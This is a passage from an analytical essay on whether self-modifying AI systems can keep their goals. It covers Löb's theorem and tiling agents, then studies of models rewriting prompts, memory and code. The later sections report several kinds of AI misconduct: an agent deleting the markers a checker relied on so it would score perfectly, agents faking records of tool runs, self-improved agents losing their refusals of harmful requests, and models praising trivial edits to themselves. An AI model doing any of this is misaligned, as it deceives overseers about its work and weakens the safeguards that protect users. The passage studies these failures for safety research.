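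A Gödel machine that leaves its code as it is keeps searching for better rewrites. Suppose the machine runs a factory that makes 1,000 paperclips a day, and it finds a rewrite that would raise output to 1,300. If it would probably find a rewrite that raises output to 2,000 within the next hour, and the first rewrite would rule out the second, then waiting is worth more than switching now, so the machine can't prove that it should switch. Schmidhuber concludes that any change the machine does make is the best available to it, given its resources and the way it began its search.

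A Gödel machine has to ignore every change that it can't prove is an improvement. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine will never make some good rewrites, even with unlimited computing power. A real machine would also miss those whose proofs are too long for it to find. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry anybody, since humans can't do much either when there is no proof that a change is useful. That is hard to accept, because people install new software every day on the grounds that it has worked well for others, and they are usually right to. A Gödel machine would have to turn down a change that was almost certain to be good if it couldn't prove that from its axioms.

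The Gödel machine's guarantee also depends on its utility function. In Schmidhuber's main example, the machine maximises the total of a reward signal, so it could validly prove that it should tamper with the signal's source.

The self-improving systems that Pu and colleagues survey don't use such proofs. They diagnose a weakness, generate a revision, evaluate it, and install it if it passes.

### Why an agent cannot prove that its own proofs are right

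When a Gödel machine replaces its proof searcher, it relies on whatever the new searcher will later approve. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this kind of reliance in a 2013 draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A "tiling" agent approves successors with the same goals and the same way of deciding, so the pattern repeats from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor.

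Suppose a program has to keep a factory from burning down. It takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe in a formal theory T, which is a set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. To justify handing control to a faster successor that follows the same rule, the program reasons as follows.

1. If the successor takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe.
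2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every action that the successor takes is safe.

Line 1 follows from the successor's code, and line 3 follows from the other two. But the program acts only on what it can prove in T, so it must also prove line 2 in T. It can't avoid this by predicting the successor's actions, because the successor is supposed to find actions that the program would not have found. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The program therefore has to base its trust in a more capable successor on general facts about how the successor decides.

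Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, blocks line 2. The theorem is that, for any statement φ, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. Here □φ means "T proves φ". So the program can establish that T is right about a particular action only if it can prove directly that the action is safe. It would have to approve every action itself, which would make a successor pointless.

The proof of the theorem is short. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

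1. Gödel's method for making statements refer to themselves yields a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then φ". T proves that L is equivalent to □L → φ.
2. T therefore proves L → (□L → φ). Anyone can check a proof mechanically, and T is strong enough to describe such a check, so T also proves □(L → (□L → φ)). From this it derives □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. For the same reason, T proves □L → □□L. Together with the previous line, this gives □L → □φ.
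4. T proves □φ → φ by assumption, so it proves □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. Since T proves L, it also proves □L. By line 4, it proves φ.

This derivation works for any φ. If T could prove □φ → φ for every statement φ, including "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent theory therefore can't establish that everything it proves is true.

The difficulty also arises outside theories of arithmetic. The derivation uses a self-referring sentence and three simple rules about provability, and many standard models of knowledge and belief contain the same rules. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of the most common logics in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent once an agent can form self-referring sentences about its own beliefs. It proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency while keeping a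 plausible account of human-like knowledge and belief.

### Three generations

A program can still prove that a theory weaker than its own is right. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Let PA₁ be PA plus the assumption that whatever PA proves is true, and let PA₂ be PA₁ plus the assumption that whatever PA₁ proves is true.

| Generation | Acts on proofs in | Can approve a successor that acts on proofs in |
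|---|---|---|
| First | PA₂ | PA₁ |
| Second | PA₁ | PA |
| Third | PA | only something weaker than PA |

The first program approves the second because it assumes that PA₁ is right, and the second approves the third because it assumes that PA is right. The third can't approve a program that reasons as it does. The makers could have given the first program more of these added assumptions, but each generation uses one up, so a billion upgrades would take a billion assumptions.

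The successors also get worse at mathematics. For example, PA₁ proves that PA is consistent, which PA itself can't do if it is consistent. The third program may run on faster hardware and know more about factories than the first, but it must reject some sound arguments that the first would accept.

Refusing to build successors doesn't solve the problem. Tomorrow's version of the program will also act on proofs in T, so today's version can't prove that it is safe to leave itself running. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano asks why an agent without some form of trust in its own reasoning should believe that its continued existence is valuable. A program that can't prove either its present code or a rewritten version safe has no particular reason to prefer the present code.

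The makers could build a fixed checker, a part of the program that is protected from all changes and accepts a new version of any other part only with a proof that the new version is safe. This works well for a part that doesn't itself reason from proofs, such as a routine for sorting a list. But if the new part decides what to do by proving things, the checker has to show that these proofs will be right, and line 2 applies again.

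*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, suggests a stricter arrangement in which the second agent may think but not act. The first agent then has to decide only whether to accept particular conclusions, which is easier than giving the second agent general permission to act on them. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. However, the original decision-maker would stay in charge, so the machine could not use this method to replace the decision-maker with a better one.

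### Trust with a countdown

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways for a series of programs to continue indefinitely without falling below a chosen level of strength. One of them, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. The theory contains an unspecified whole number κ, which works like a countdown. In place of line 2, it has a weaker axiom: if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then that statement is true of κ − 1.

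To show that the factory will be safe for κ days, the program first checks today's actions itself. From tomorrow, the successor will act only if it can prove that the factory will be safe for κ days. Under the weaker axiom, any such proof guarantees safety for κ − 1 days. Adding today makes κ days, so the program can approve the handover. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way.

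Löb's theorem causes no problem here, because the theory never gets back the exact statement it proved. The axiom is also true for every value of κ. When κ is 0, the axiom has no effect, so the theory is as sound as ordinary arithmetic. Whatever the theory proves is therefore true when κ is 0, which makes the axiom true when κ is 1, and so on for each larger κ.

The countdown limits what an agent can prove to a finite period, but some such limit is desirable, because an agent with unlimited trust in its own future reasoning may be worse off than one without it. Suppose a program that trusted its successors completely had to press a button eventually, with no deadline. Each day it could conclude that tomorrow's version would make sure the button got pressed, and so not press it. Tomorrow's version could reason the same way, and no version would ever press it. Yudkowsky calls this the procrastination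 paradox.

Parametric polymorphism answers the original objection for agents that act only on proof in a world that follows fixed rules. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their formalism to deterministic environments that the agent knows only in part, and they had a very crude version for probabilities. They left open how an agent should approve successors when it must weigh uncertain outcomes, as any agent in the real world does. The usual proof methods don't carry over, because new evidence can change a probability without affecting the validity of a proof.

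### Trust without proof

An agent that reasons with probabilities could treat its successor's conclusions as strong evidence, without needing to prove them true. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. That removes one obstacle, but an agent that reasons about its own probabilities faces similar puzzles.

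Suppose an agent considers the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 50 per cent". If it gives 49 per cent, the sentence is true, and an agent that knows its own probabilities should be certain of it. If it gives 51 per cent, the sentence is false. Christiano would say that the agent should change its mind, because learning its own probability is new evidence. This is sensible advice for a person, but it doesn't give a program a stable set of probabilities.

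In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a solution they called probabilistic reflection. Their agent knows its own probabilities to any precision, but never exactly. It can therefore give the sentence a probability of exactly 50 per cent and remain unsure whether that probability is slightly below 50 per cent. They proved that a consistent assignment of this kind exists, but no computer could calculate it.

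Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, can be computed in principle. It treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a betting market. Philosophers have long argued that a rational person's probabilities should never let a bookmaker guarantee a profit by betting against her. This standard is too demanding for an agent that hasn't had time to work out everything that follows from its beliefs, because a bookmaker who has done the calculations can always beat it. Garrabrant and colleagues instead require that no bettor with limited computing power can make unlimited profits from the agent without risking more than a fixed sum.

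An agent that can't yet calculate a distant digit of π should learn to give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10 per cent. If it kept favouring sevens, a simple betting program could keep profiting by betting against them. If the agent's later estimates are better than its present ones, a bettor could also profit whenever the agent failed to defer to them, so in the long run the agent learns to trust its future judgement.

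The guarantees of logical induction hold only in the long run. As Demski and colleagues explain, the early beliefs of such an agent can be almost anything, because it hasn't yet had time to correct them. Logical induction shows that an agent can come to trust its own reasoning without contradiction, but not that this trust is well placed at any particular moment. This matters when an agent is about to change itself for the first time.

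A related proposal concerns heuristic estimators, procedures that estimate a quantity from incomplete arguments and revise the estimate when they receive better ones. An estimator that trusts itself should raise its estimate of a quantity when it receives an argument that another argument exists for the quantity being large, even before it receives that other argument. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests, without proving it, that an estimator could plausibly trust itself in this way, because Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to conclusions that remain open to revision.

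### Agents with no reason to change

Everitt and colleagues had proved that an ideal agent can modify itself safely if it judges changes by its current goals, but they assumed the agent knows exactly which policy each change would install. Demski and colleagues looked for a tiling theorem for updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, because they knew of no published one. An agent that follows this theory chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

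In the standard example, a perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 dollars. After seeing heads, most agents would refuse because paying brings them nothing, so before the flip they have a reason to rewrite themselves into agents that pay. An updateless agent doesn't need to rewrite itself because it would already pay after heads.

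In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, deciding how it would respond to every situation it might meet. Demski and colleagues show that if results depend only on how the agent behaves, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because pretending to do so would work equally well. For example, if a robot could improve its results by altering its circuits with a soldering iron, it could get the same results by pretending to use the iron and then behaving exactly as the altered robot would have.

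We learn very little from the result, as its discoverers admit. An agent that has already chosen every response never has to trust a later version of itself, and no real agent could plan its whole life in a single calculation.

In the other, more realistic version of the theory, the agent chooses one response at a time and is unsure what it will choose in other situations. This can lead to bad choices. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a probability q that its other choice is green, then pressing green is worth 10q and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q). It will press red if q is less than a third, and it would do better by rewriting itself to choose both responses together.

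Demski and colleagues therefore assume that the agent faces no coordination problems of this sort. With several further assumptions, they prove that the agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. The result is consistent with the Vingean principle, because the agent only has to know that it will follow the same decision rule later, not what it will do.

Some of the further assumptions are severe. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and cannot trigger another modification. The agent must also expect its future choices to be at least as good as the best available choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call their results mathematical sketches and say that tiling theorems are still far from yielding much practical advice. In the rest of the paper,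 they explore replacing these assumptions with something like logical induction, but so far they have only conjectures.

This theorem also leaves a gap in the argument about self-modification. In the model, an agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour, and it works out the best response without effort, so it gains nothing from a faster planner or a better memory. The theorem shows that such an agent has no reason to interfere with itself. But Premise 3 is about an agent that has excellent reasons to change itself, because its thinking is slow and limited, and that keeps its goals when it does.

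### What no automatic checker can do

A checker might be separate from the agent whose proposed changes it examines. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether such a checker could be sound and complete, meaning that it would approve every genuine improvement and nothing else. They require the checker to be a computer program that always reaches a decision.

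No checker can always correctly decide whether a replacement program would score higher than the existing one, even when a program simply scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the existing program scores 0, and the replacement runs the checker on itself, then outputs 0 if approved and 1 if rejected. The checker is wrong either way, because the replacement scores higher than the existing program only if the checker rejects it.

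Weakening the requirements doesn't solve the problem. A search program that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals that contains at least one fails for a similar reason. So does a checker that makes random choices and is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Keeping the checker secret makes the troublesome program harder to write, but the program still exists.

The result rules out a checker that judges every possible program correctly. It doesn't mean that safe self-modification is impossible, as Moser and colleagues say. A designed reasoner would choose which programs to propose, and it could choose ones it knows how to prove things about. Similarly, no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop, but anybody can see that a program that only prints "hello" will stop.

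A checker can also be perfectly reliable if it is allowed to miss some improvements. It could accept a change only with a proof that the change is an improvement, as the Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues show that such a checker must miss infinitely many improvements. Proving that a new program is better requires proving that the old one fails, and a program may fail by running forever without any proof that it will.

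The checker could instead set a time limit. If it runs each of a fixed number of proposals for at most a million steps, it can find every improvement that shows up within that limit. The trick program no longer works, because it has to run the checker on itself first, and that takes more than a million steps. But the checker measures only what happens within the limit, and a series of changes that it approves can still make the agent worse.

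Designing a reasoner therefore means choosing which good changes to give up. This drawback is limited, because an agent that misses some improvements still keeps its goal, and the argument requires only that a designed reasoner be safer than a human-like mind. It would be a serious drawback if less careful rivals were improving at full speed.

### Proofs about code and effects in the world

Programmers have already proved important properties of useful programs. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues described a machine-checked proof that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of C code, behaves exactly as its specification requires. The proof, about 200,000 lines long, assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, made no mistakes. This is good evidence that people can prove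 things about programs they have designed to be verified, but much weaker evidence that they could do so for a program with the abilities of a human mind, which would presumably be far larger and for which nobody has a specification.

Even a complete proof about an AI's code does not establish what the AI will do to the world. Suppose a program at the paperclip factory proves that its new planner always finds the plan with the highest score in its model of the factory. If the model is wrong about the supply of steel, the plan may still fail. Yudkowsky accepts this limit and writes that the kind of logic he and Herreshoff used is a poor fit for almost any environment outside a computer chip.

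The objection matters less for keeping goals than for achieving them. The old planner used the same mistaken model, so the program has lost nothing by changing planners. A proof can show that a successor still aims to make paperclips even if nobody can prove how many it will make.

But a goal about the world also depends on how the program understands the world. When de Blanc's agent discovered that its corridor had an extra location, the old goal did not determine what the agent should want. A proof that a successor has exactly the same goal file would be irrelevant if the successor also had a new theory of physics in which the words of the goal referred to nothing. Proving that a successor has the same goal in the relevant sense would require a formal definition of that sense, and none of the proposals above gives one. This seems a more serious gap in the case for premise 3 than Löb's theorem,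 because logicians have found partial ways around the theorem.

### Whether the problem needs its own solution

Christiano doubts that stable self-improvement deserves much separate attention. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an agent that shares its makers' values and estimates things as well as they do. When it considers building a successor, it has to estimate how good the result would be, which is a question like any other. He argues that because the agent estimates as well as a person, it won't consistently overrate or underrate its successors, so it needs no special theory of trust. He thinks researchers who build an agent with human abilities will have solved the problem along the way, or can hand it to the agent.

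He also thinks that talk of a billion changes is misleading. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each make a system more than 13 times as productive, and by then it can redo its makers' safety work better than they did. Developers could also save up small changes and install them in batches. He estimates that waiting for each 30 per cent gain would slow progress by less than a quarter. With only ten changes, a failure rate of 1 in 100 for each gives about a 90 per cent chance of keeping the goal, and ordinary testing can establish a failure rate that low.

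If each of a hundred million edits has an independent chance of spoiling the goal, batching them is as dangerous as making them one at a time. Christiano argues that the risks are not independent. Ordinary software has many small features, and although it often fails, it fails far less often than one would expect if each feature's risk were independent. A tester can also examine a whole batch before anyone relies on it.

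He is most concerned about mistakes that leave a program working almost exactly as before but make it pursue something slightly different and hide the fact. He thinks such mistakes are much rarer than ordinary bugs. He adds that bugs are hardest to deal with when an enemy is looking for them, and that designing an AI generally involves no such enemy.

According to Moser and colleagues, a system that proposes changes to itself often learns what its checker will accept and produces changes that pass without being improvements. They describe this as routine in current practice. It can happen even when the system isn't hostile, because if developers keep the proposals that pass, the process as a whole searches for weaknesses in the checker much as an enemy would. This undermines the case for relying on tests alone, though an earlier version that watches its successor at work and reads its reasoning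 is harder to satisfy than a fixed test.

Some researchers worry that a first AI with mistaken standards of reasoning would pass them on permanently. If its makers left out some valid kind of argument, the AI would regard it as an error and build successors that reject it too. Christiano replies that an agent that cares about accurate predictions will adopt whatever ways of reasoning produce them. He points out that humans trust themselves because they have seen how often they turn out to be right, not because of an axiom.

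This reply is persuasive about reasoning but not about values. An agent that reasons badly will see its predictions fail, but it may not notice a slight change in its goals. Christiano starts with an agent that shares its makers' values and judges its successors well, which is much of what people would have to build under premise 3. If he is right that good judgement is enough, designed reasoners also lose some of their advantage, since a cautious upload with a good record could rely on its judgement too. The designed reasoner would still have a structure that makes the judgement easier.

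### How far premise 3 is established

The work on tiling agents starts from an agent with a known goal and a known way of deciding. Suber doubted whether a mind of human ability could have parts that simple. If its understanding of the world consisted of billions of numbers that nobody could interpret, its makers couldn't write down the goal or the theory that the proofs require. Logic can't settle whether a general intelligence has to be that hard to interpret.

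A reader of Yudkowsky's 2013 post made a similar objection to the whole line of research, arguing that there are so many possible AI designs that work on any one of them is very unlikely to apply to the AI people eventually build. Yudkowsky compared his work to chess theory. A description of perfect play with unlimited computing power is far from a working chess program, but someone who couldn't give even that description wouldn't understand chess well enough to write the program. He acknowledged that nobody can be certain the comparison holds for self-modifying AI. Researchers so far have only part of the equivalent description for such an AI. They can explain how an agent might, under strong assumptions, trust successors that reason as it does, but not how it could recognise its own goal in a successor that understands the world differently.

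None of the theorems shows that a designed reasoner is impossible. Löb's theorem rules out one kind of trust, and Moser and colleagues rule out a checker for all programs, but an agent could work without either. Premise 3 is therefore a reasonable conjecture, with good support for small programs and very little for whole minds. The support is strongest for modest changes. A program that replaces its sorting routine only has to prove that the new routine sorts correctly, and programmers already write such proofs. It faces the Löbian obstacle only when it tries to replace the part of itself that determines which proofs it accepts.

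## What trained AI systems do when they are modified

Researchers can observe what trained systems, such as large language models, do when they are modified. They can't observe a designed reasoner with general abilities changing itself, because nobody has built one.

An AI system built around a language model has several parts that people, or the system itself, can change.

| Part | What it is | Can people read it? | How to undo a change |
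|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | instructions that the model reads before each conversation | yes | put back the old text |
| Memory | notes from earlier tasks that the model sees during later ones | yes | delete the notes |
| Surrounding code | the program that gives the model tools and arranges its work into steps | yes | put back the old version |
| Weights | billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds to any text | only in small part | restore a saved copy |

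An AI system's prompt, memory and surrounding code resemble the parts of a designed reasoner, because they are stored separately and people can compare them before and after a change. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, call this outer layer the harness and regard an agent's editing of its own harness as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. The weights are more like a brain, since no single number among them stands for honesty or caution. But a company can copy the weights exactly and restore the copy after a bad change, which nobody can do with a brain.

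A language model can read a prompt and still may not know what it will do, because a prompt has an effect only through the weights. A designed reasoner could work out the consequences of an edit in advance, but a language model can only guess at them or try the edit and see.

### Models that rewrite their own prompts

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models the tools to rewrite their own system prompts. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tested it by talking to a copy of itself that used the draft, and wrote up the results. It could then adopt the draft, reject it, or declare that no further change would help. A model that adopted a draft left a message for its successor explaining the change, and the next round began. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds.

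Stroganov used three instructions. The first set no goal and let the model use the tools freely. The second asked it to create a happier version of itself, and the third asked for a better version, leaving the model to decide what "better" meant. All three allowed the model to stop. Each model was run three times with each instruction, for a total of 54 runs.

| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Drafts it rejected | Blind comparison: new prompt better / old prompt better / no clear difference |
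|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro (Google) | 2 of 9 | 44% | not tested |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

Both Claude models stopped in every run, usually within a few rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only 11 per cent of its runs, and Stroganov let one of those runs continue for 101 rounds without it stopping. In round 50 of that run, GPT-4o described its new prompt as a "remarkable evolution", although it had mostly swapped adjectives, such as "Enhanced" for "Unbounded". Grok-4 once called its result "a genuine step forward" after adding "health literacy" to a list.

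The instruction affected how often models stopped, though less than the choice of model did. Models stopped in 15 of 18 runs when the instruction gave them no goal, in 9 when it was to pursue happiness, and in 7 when it was to become better. Grok-4 always stopped under the first two instructions and never under the third.

To test whether the changes were improvements, Stroganov took questions that the models had used in their own tests and generated new answers with the old and new prompts. The same model, running with the old prompt, then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. Its choice counted only if it stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. This is close to what premise 1 requires, since the earlier version judges how its successor behaves.

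By this test, GPT-4o's rewriting made no detectable difference at any of the 20 steps Stroganov sampled. GPT-5.1 made itself worse more often than better, because its prompts grew long and its answers became wordy and less concrete. Claude Opus did best, but it won mostly when its first prompt was compared with no prompt. The two Claude models made only six later changes in total, and these were no more likely to help than to harm. Across all the models, a first prompt beat an empty one in just 9 of 16 comparisons.

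This is less surprising given an influential finding, cited in Chen and colleagues' survey, that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse by trying. Stroganov's models had no outside feedback. In 631 notes explaining their decisions, the models never considered that a test conversation might have gone well by chance.

Each model judged its own answers, so the comparison can show that GPT-4o couldn't tell its versions apart, but not that nobody could. Three runs per condition is also very few. Claude helped to write the paper, which Stroganov discloses as a possible source of bias. Newer models have since overtaken all six, and the exact stopping rates will probably not last. The more durable result is that a model can be sure it is improving its answers even though it can't detect any improvement when it compares them.

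### Stated values and actual behaviour

The values the models wrote into their prompts were fairly persistent. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, beginning with the first prompt, and no model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value. But the models also added and dropped individual values. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model dropped at least one of four basic groups of value words (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) that it had used earlier.

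In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet was asked to become happier and cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The new prompt no longer mentioned helpfulness or uncertainty. GPT-4o, given the same instruction, had removed every reference to being an AI by the tenth round.

The change in Sonnet's prompt doesn't show that it had stopped caring about being helpful. Its weights hadn't changed, and years of work had gone into training models like it to be helpful. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting, each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. The prompts seem mostly to describe tendencies that training had already produced. A model that rewrites its prompt is therefore more like a person revising her New Year's resolutions than like the woman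 at the control panel. A person can stay kind without making it a resolution, and resolving to be kind every year may not stop her from becoming less so.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, looked for drift in a model's answers instead of its prompts. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, revise its answers to 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and factual accuracy for up to 20 cycles. They calculated a "Goal Drift Index", which combines changes in the meaning, wording, format and statistical pattern of the answers, giving the most weight to meaning.

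The model's programming answers improved by 18 per cent and its mathematical answers by 17 per cent, and it broke none of the rules the researchers had set for these tasks. Its factual answers improved by only 4 per cent, and it broke the rules 170 times. In more than half of these cases, the model made something up.

Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35, below the limit of 0.44, but the procedure halted any task that passed the limit, which makes the low average less reassuring. The index also measures changes in text, which may have little to do with goals. Correcting a wrong answer changes the meaning of the text, and a model with new goals might still give the same answers to arithmetic problems. The paper's figures are not entirely reliable either. It reports that 173 of the 189 tasks settled down, but gives this as 27.5 per cent in one place and, correctly, as 91.5 per cent in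 another. The difference between subjects is more informative. A program can check whether code runs or a sum is correct, but it is much harder to check automatically whether a fluent claim is true.

### Improvement that weakens restraint

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what agents do after improving themselves in ordinary ways. One coding agent spent three rounds fixing software bugs and stored the strategies it had learned. Another system searched for a better way to arrange its steps for writing programs. The researchers asked both systems for harmful code before and after the improvement. They then tried to repair the damage by adding a reminder, for example that memories were only for reference and that the agent must decide for itself.

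| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals after the attempted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of bug-fixing strategies | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Arrangement of steps | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The new arrangement of steps had the model write three solutions and then combine them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed solution, which was also the most harmful one when someone asked for malicious software. Neither system's weights had changed, and nothing in the new arrangement looked dangerous.

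The first result may exaggerate the effect of experience, because the comparison agent had no memory, and any long text about programming might have distracted the model from the harm in a request. A simulated customer-service agent gives clearer evidence that particular experiences matter. It was stable for about 60 rounds, then suddenly began to behave badly. Its records showed that it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then associated refunds with good ratings.

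Changes to the weights had similar effects, but more gradually. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on tasks they had invented themselves, and all of them became less safe, even when the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. An agent that learned to operate a computer stopped avoiding phishing sites. Extra safety training raised one model's score from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, which was still below its score before it was modified.

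Shao and colleagues also found that agents often built insecure tools and almost never noticed malicious code hidden in software from the internet. These tests did not compare the agents with earlier versions, so they are evidence of carelessness but not of drift.

The lost refusals do look like value drift, since the later versions complied with many harmful requests of a kind that the earlier ones had refused. A simple explanation is that the agents kept changes that helped them complete tasks, and nothing in the process protected refusals, which don't help with tasks such as fixing bugs. In the terms of premise 1, each successor was judged by a score that left out most of what the earlier version had been trained to care about. A developer could add harmful requests to the test and discard any change that made the agent comply with more of them, but that would protect only the behaviour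 that the developer thought to test.

A fault can also outlast the conditions that produced it. Pu and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system in which one agent rewrites another and can also rewrite its own rewriting method. Because some practice tasks involved websites with self-issued security certificates, the rewriting agent added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated tasks, even after more rounds of practice on clean tasks.

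### Testing instead of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but dropped the requirement of proof. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI agent will help. A new tool, for instance, may confuse one model and help another. Their system instead tries each change and measures the result.

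The system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and code that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the records of its own failed tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

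A version of the agent can join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because it may contain an idea that proves useful several generations later. High-scoring agents are more likely to become parents, especially if they have few offspring.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On another test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The system did less well when the original agent made all the changes, so the improved agents seem to have been better at improving themselves.

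Short tests can miss harmful changes. Zhang and colleagues first tested each new agent on ten tasks, then gave more tasks to those that did well. A change that makes an agent fail one task in twenty has about a 60 per cent chance of causing no failures in ten tasks.

An agent can also get a high score by interfering with the test. The agents sometimes produced false records of having run a tool, and the researchers asked the system to solve this problem. Their checking program relied on special markers in the agent's records to determine whether a tool had run. One agent changed a few lines to remove the code that wrote the markers, although it had been instructed not to touch them. The checker then found no false records and gave a perfect score. Everitt and colleagues had warned that a theorem about keeping goals doesn't rule out this kind of tampering with the source of a score. The researchers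 caught the tampering because the archive records every change in readable form.

This is good evidence that a trained system can improve its own code without proofs. It provides very little evidence about whether such a system would keep its values, because the model's weights never changed and the agents couldn't edit the rules for choosing parent agents. The goal was a benchmark outside the agents, which the researchers kept fixed.

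The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later refinement of the method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates an agent's promise from all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore rank highly if it tends to produce good successors. This is closer to the original Gödel machine, which values a change partly for the later changes it makes possible, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine still measures only success at programming.

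### Narrow training with broad effects

Changing a model's weights can affect its behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. Afterwards the model sometimes recommended dangerous acts, praised dictators or said that AIs should enslave humans. On eight questions the researchers had selected, it gave such answers about a fifth of the time, while the original model never did. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

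The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. That model stayed well behaved elsewhere, so the flawed code alone did not cause the broader misbehavior. One plausible explanation is that the model trained on the original requests had learned from human writing that people who secretly sabotage code are likely to be malicious in other ways, and training on the sabotage strengthened that whole malicious character.

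Work at OpenAI supports this. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found patterns of activity inside the altered models that corresponded to kinds of character, including a "toxic" one that strongly influenced the misaligned answers. They also reversed most of the damage by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the same broad misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips, even in a model with only half a billion weights.

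In all these experiments, somebody had deliberately chosen bad examples. Shao and colleagues point out that the agents they studied went wrong without such examples. But in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found something similar in a more realistic setting. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider effects, although it still cheated.

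Modifying a trained AI system can have unexpected side effects, as modifying a brain can. A dopamine agonist prescribed for stiffness can lead to gambling, and training a model on code can lead it to praise tyrants. In both cases, one change can affect several traits because those traits share some of the same mechanisms.

But engineers have advantages that doctors lack. They can ask the altered model thousands of questions before anyone uses it, compare it with an exact copy of the original, and discard it if it is worse. They can sometimes find the affected pattern inside it, and they can undo much of the harm with a short course of training, perhaps because the traits that went bad together also recover together. A trained system is about as entangled as a brain but far easier to test and restore. These advantages belong to whoever holds the original copy, though. A model that altered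 its own weights and then used the altered weights to judge the result would be in much the same position as the woman who turned down her anxiety.

### Whether models have values definite enough to keep

An agent must have values before it can preserve them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of about 500, and checked whether a single utility function could account for the choices. The fit improved as models became more capable. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, like the one among Memphis, New York and Chicago.

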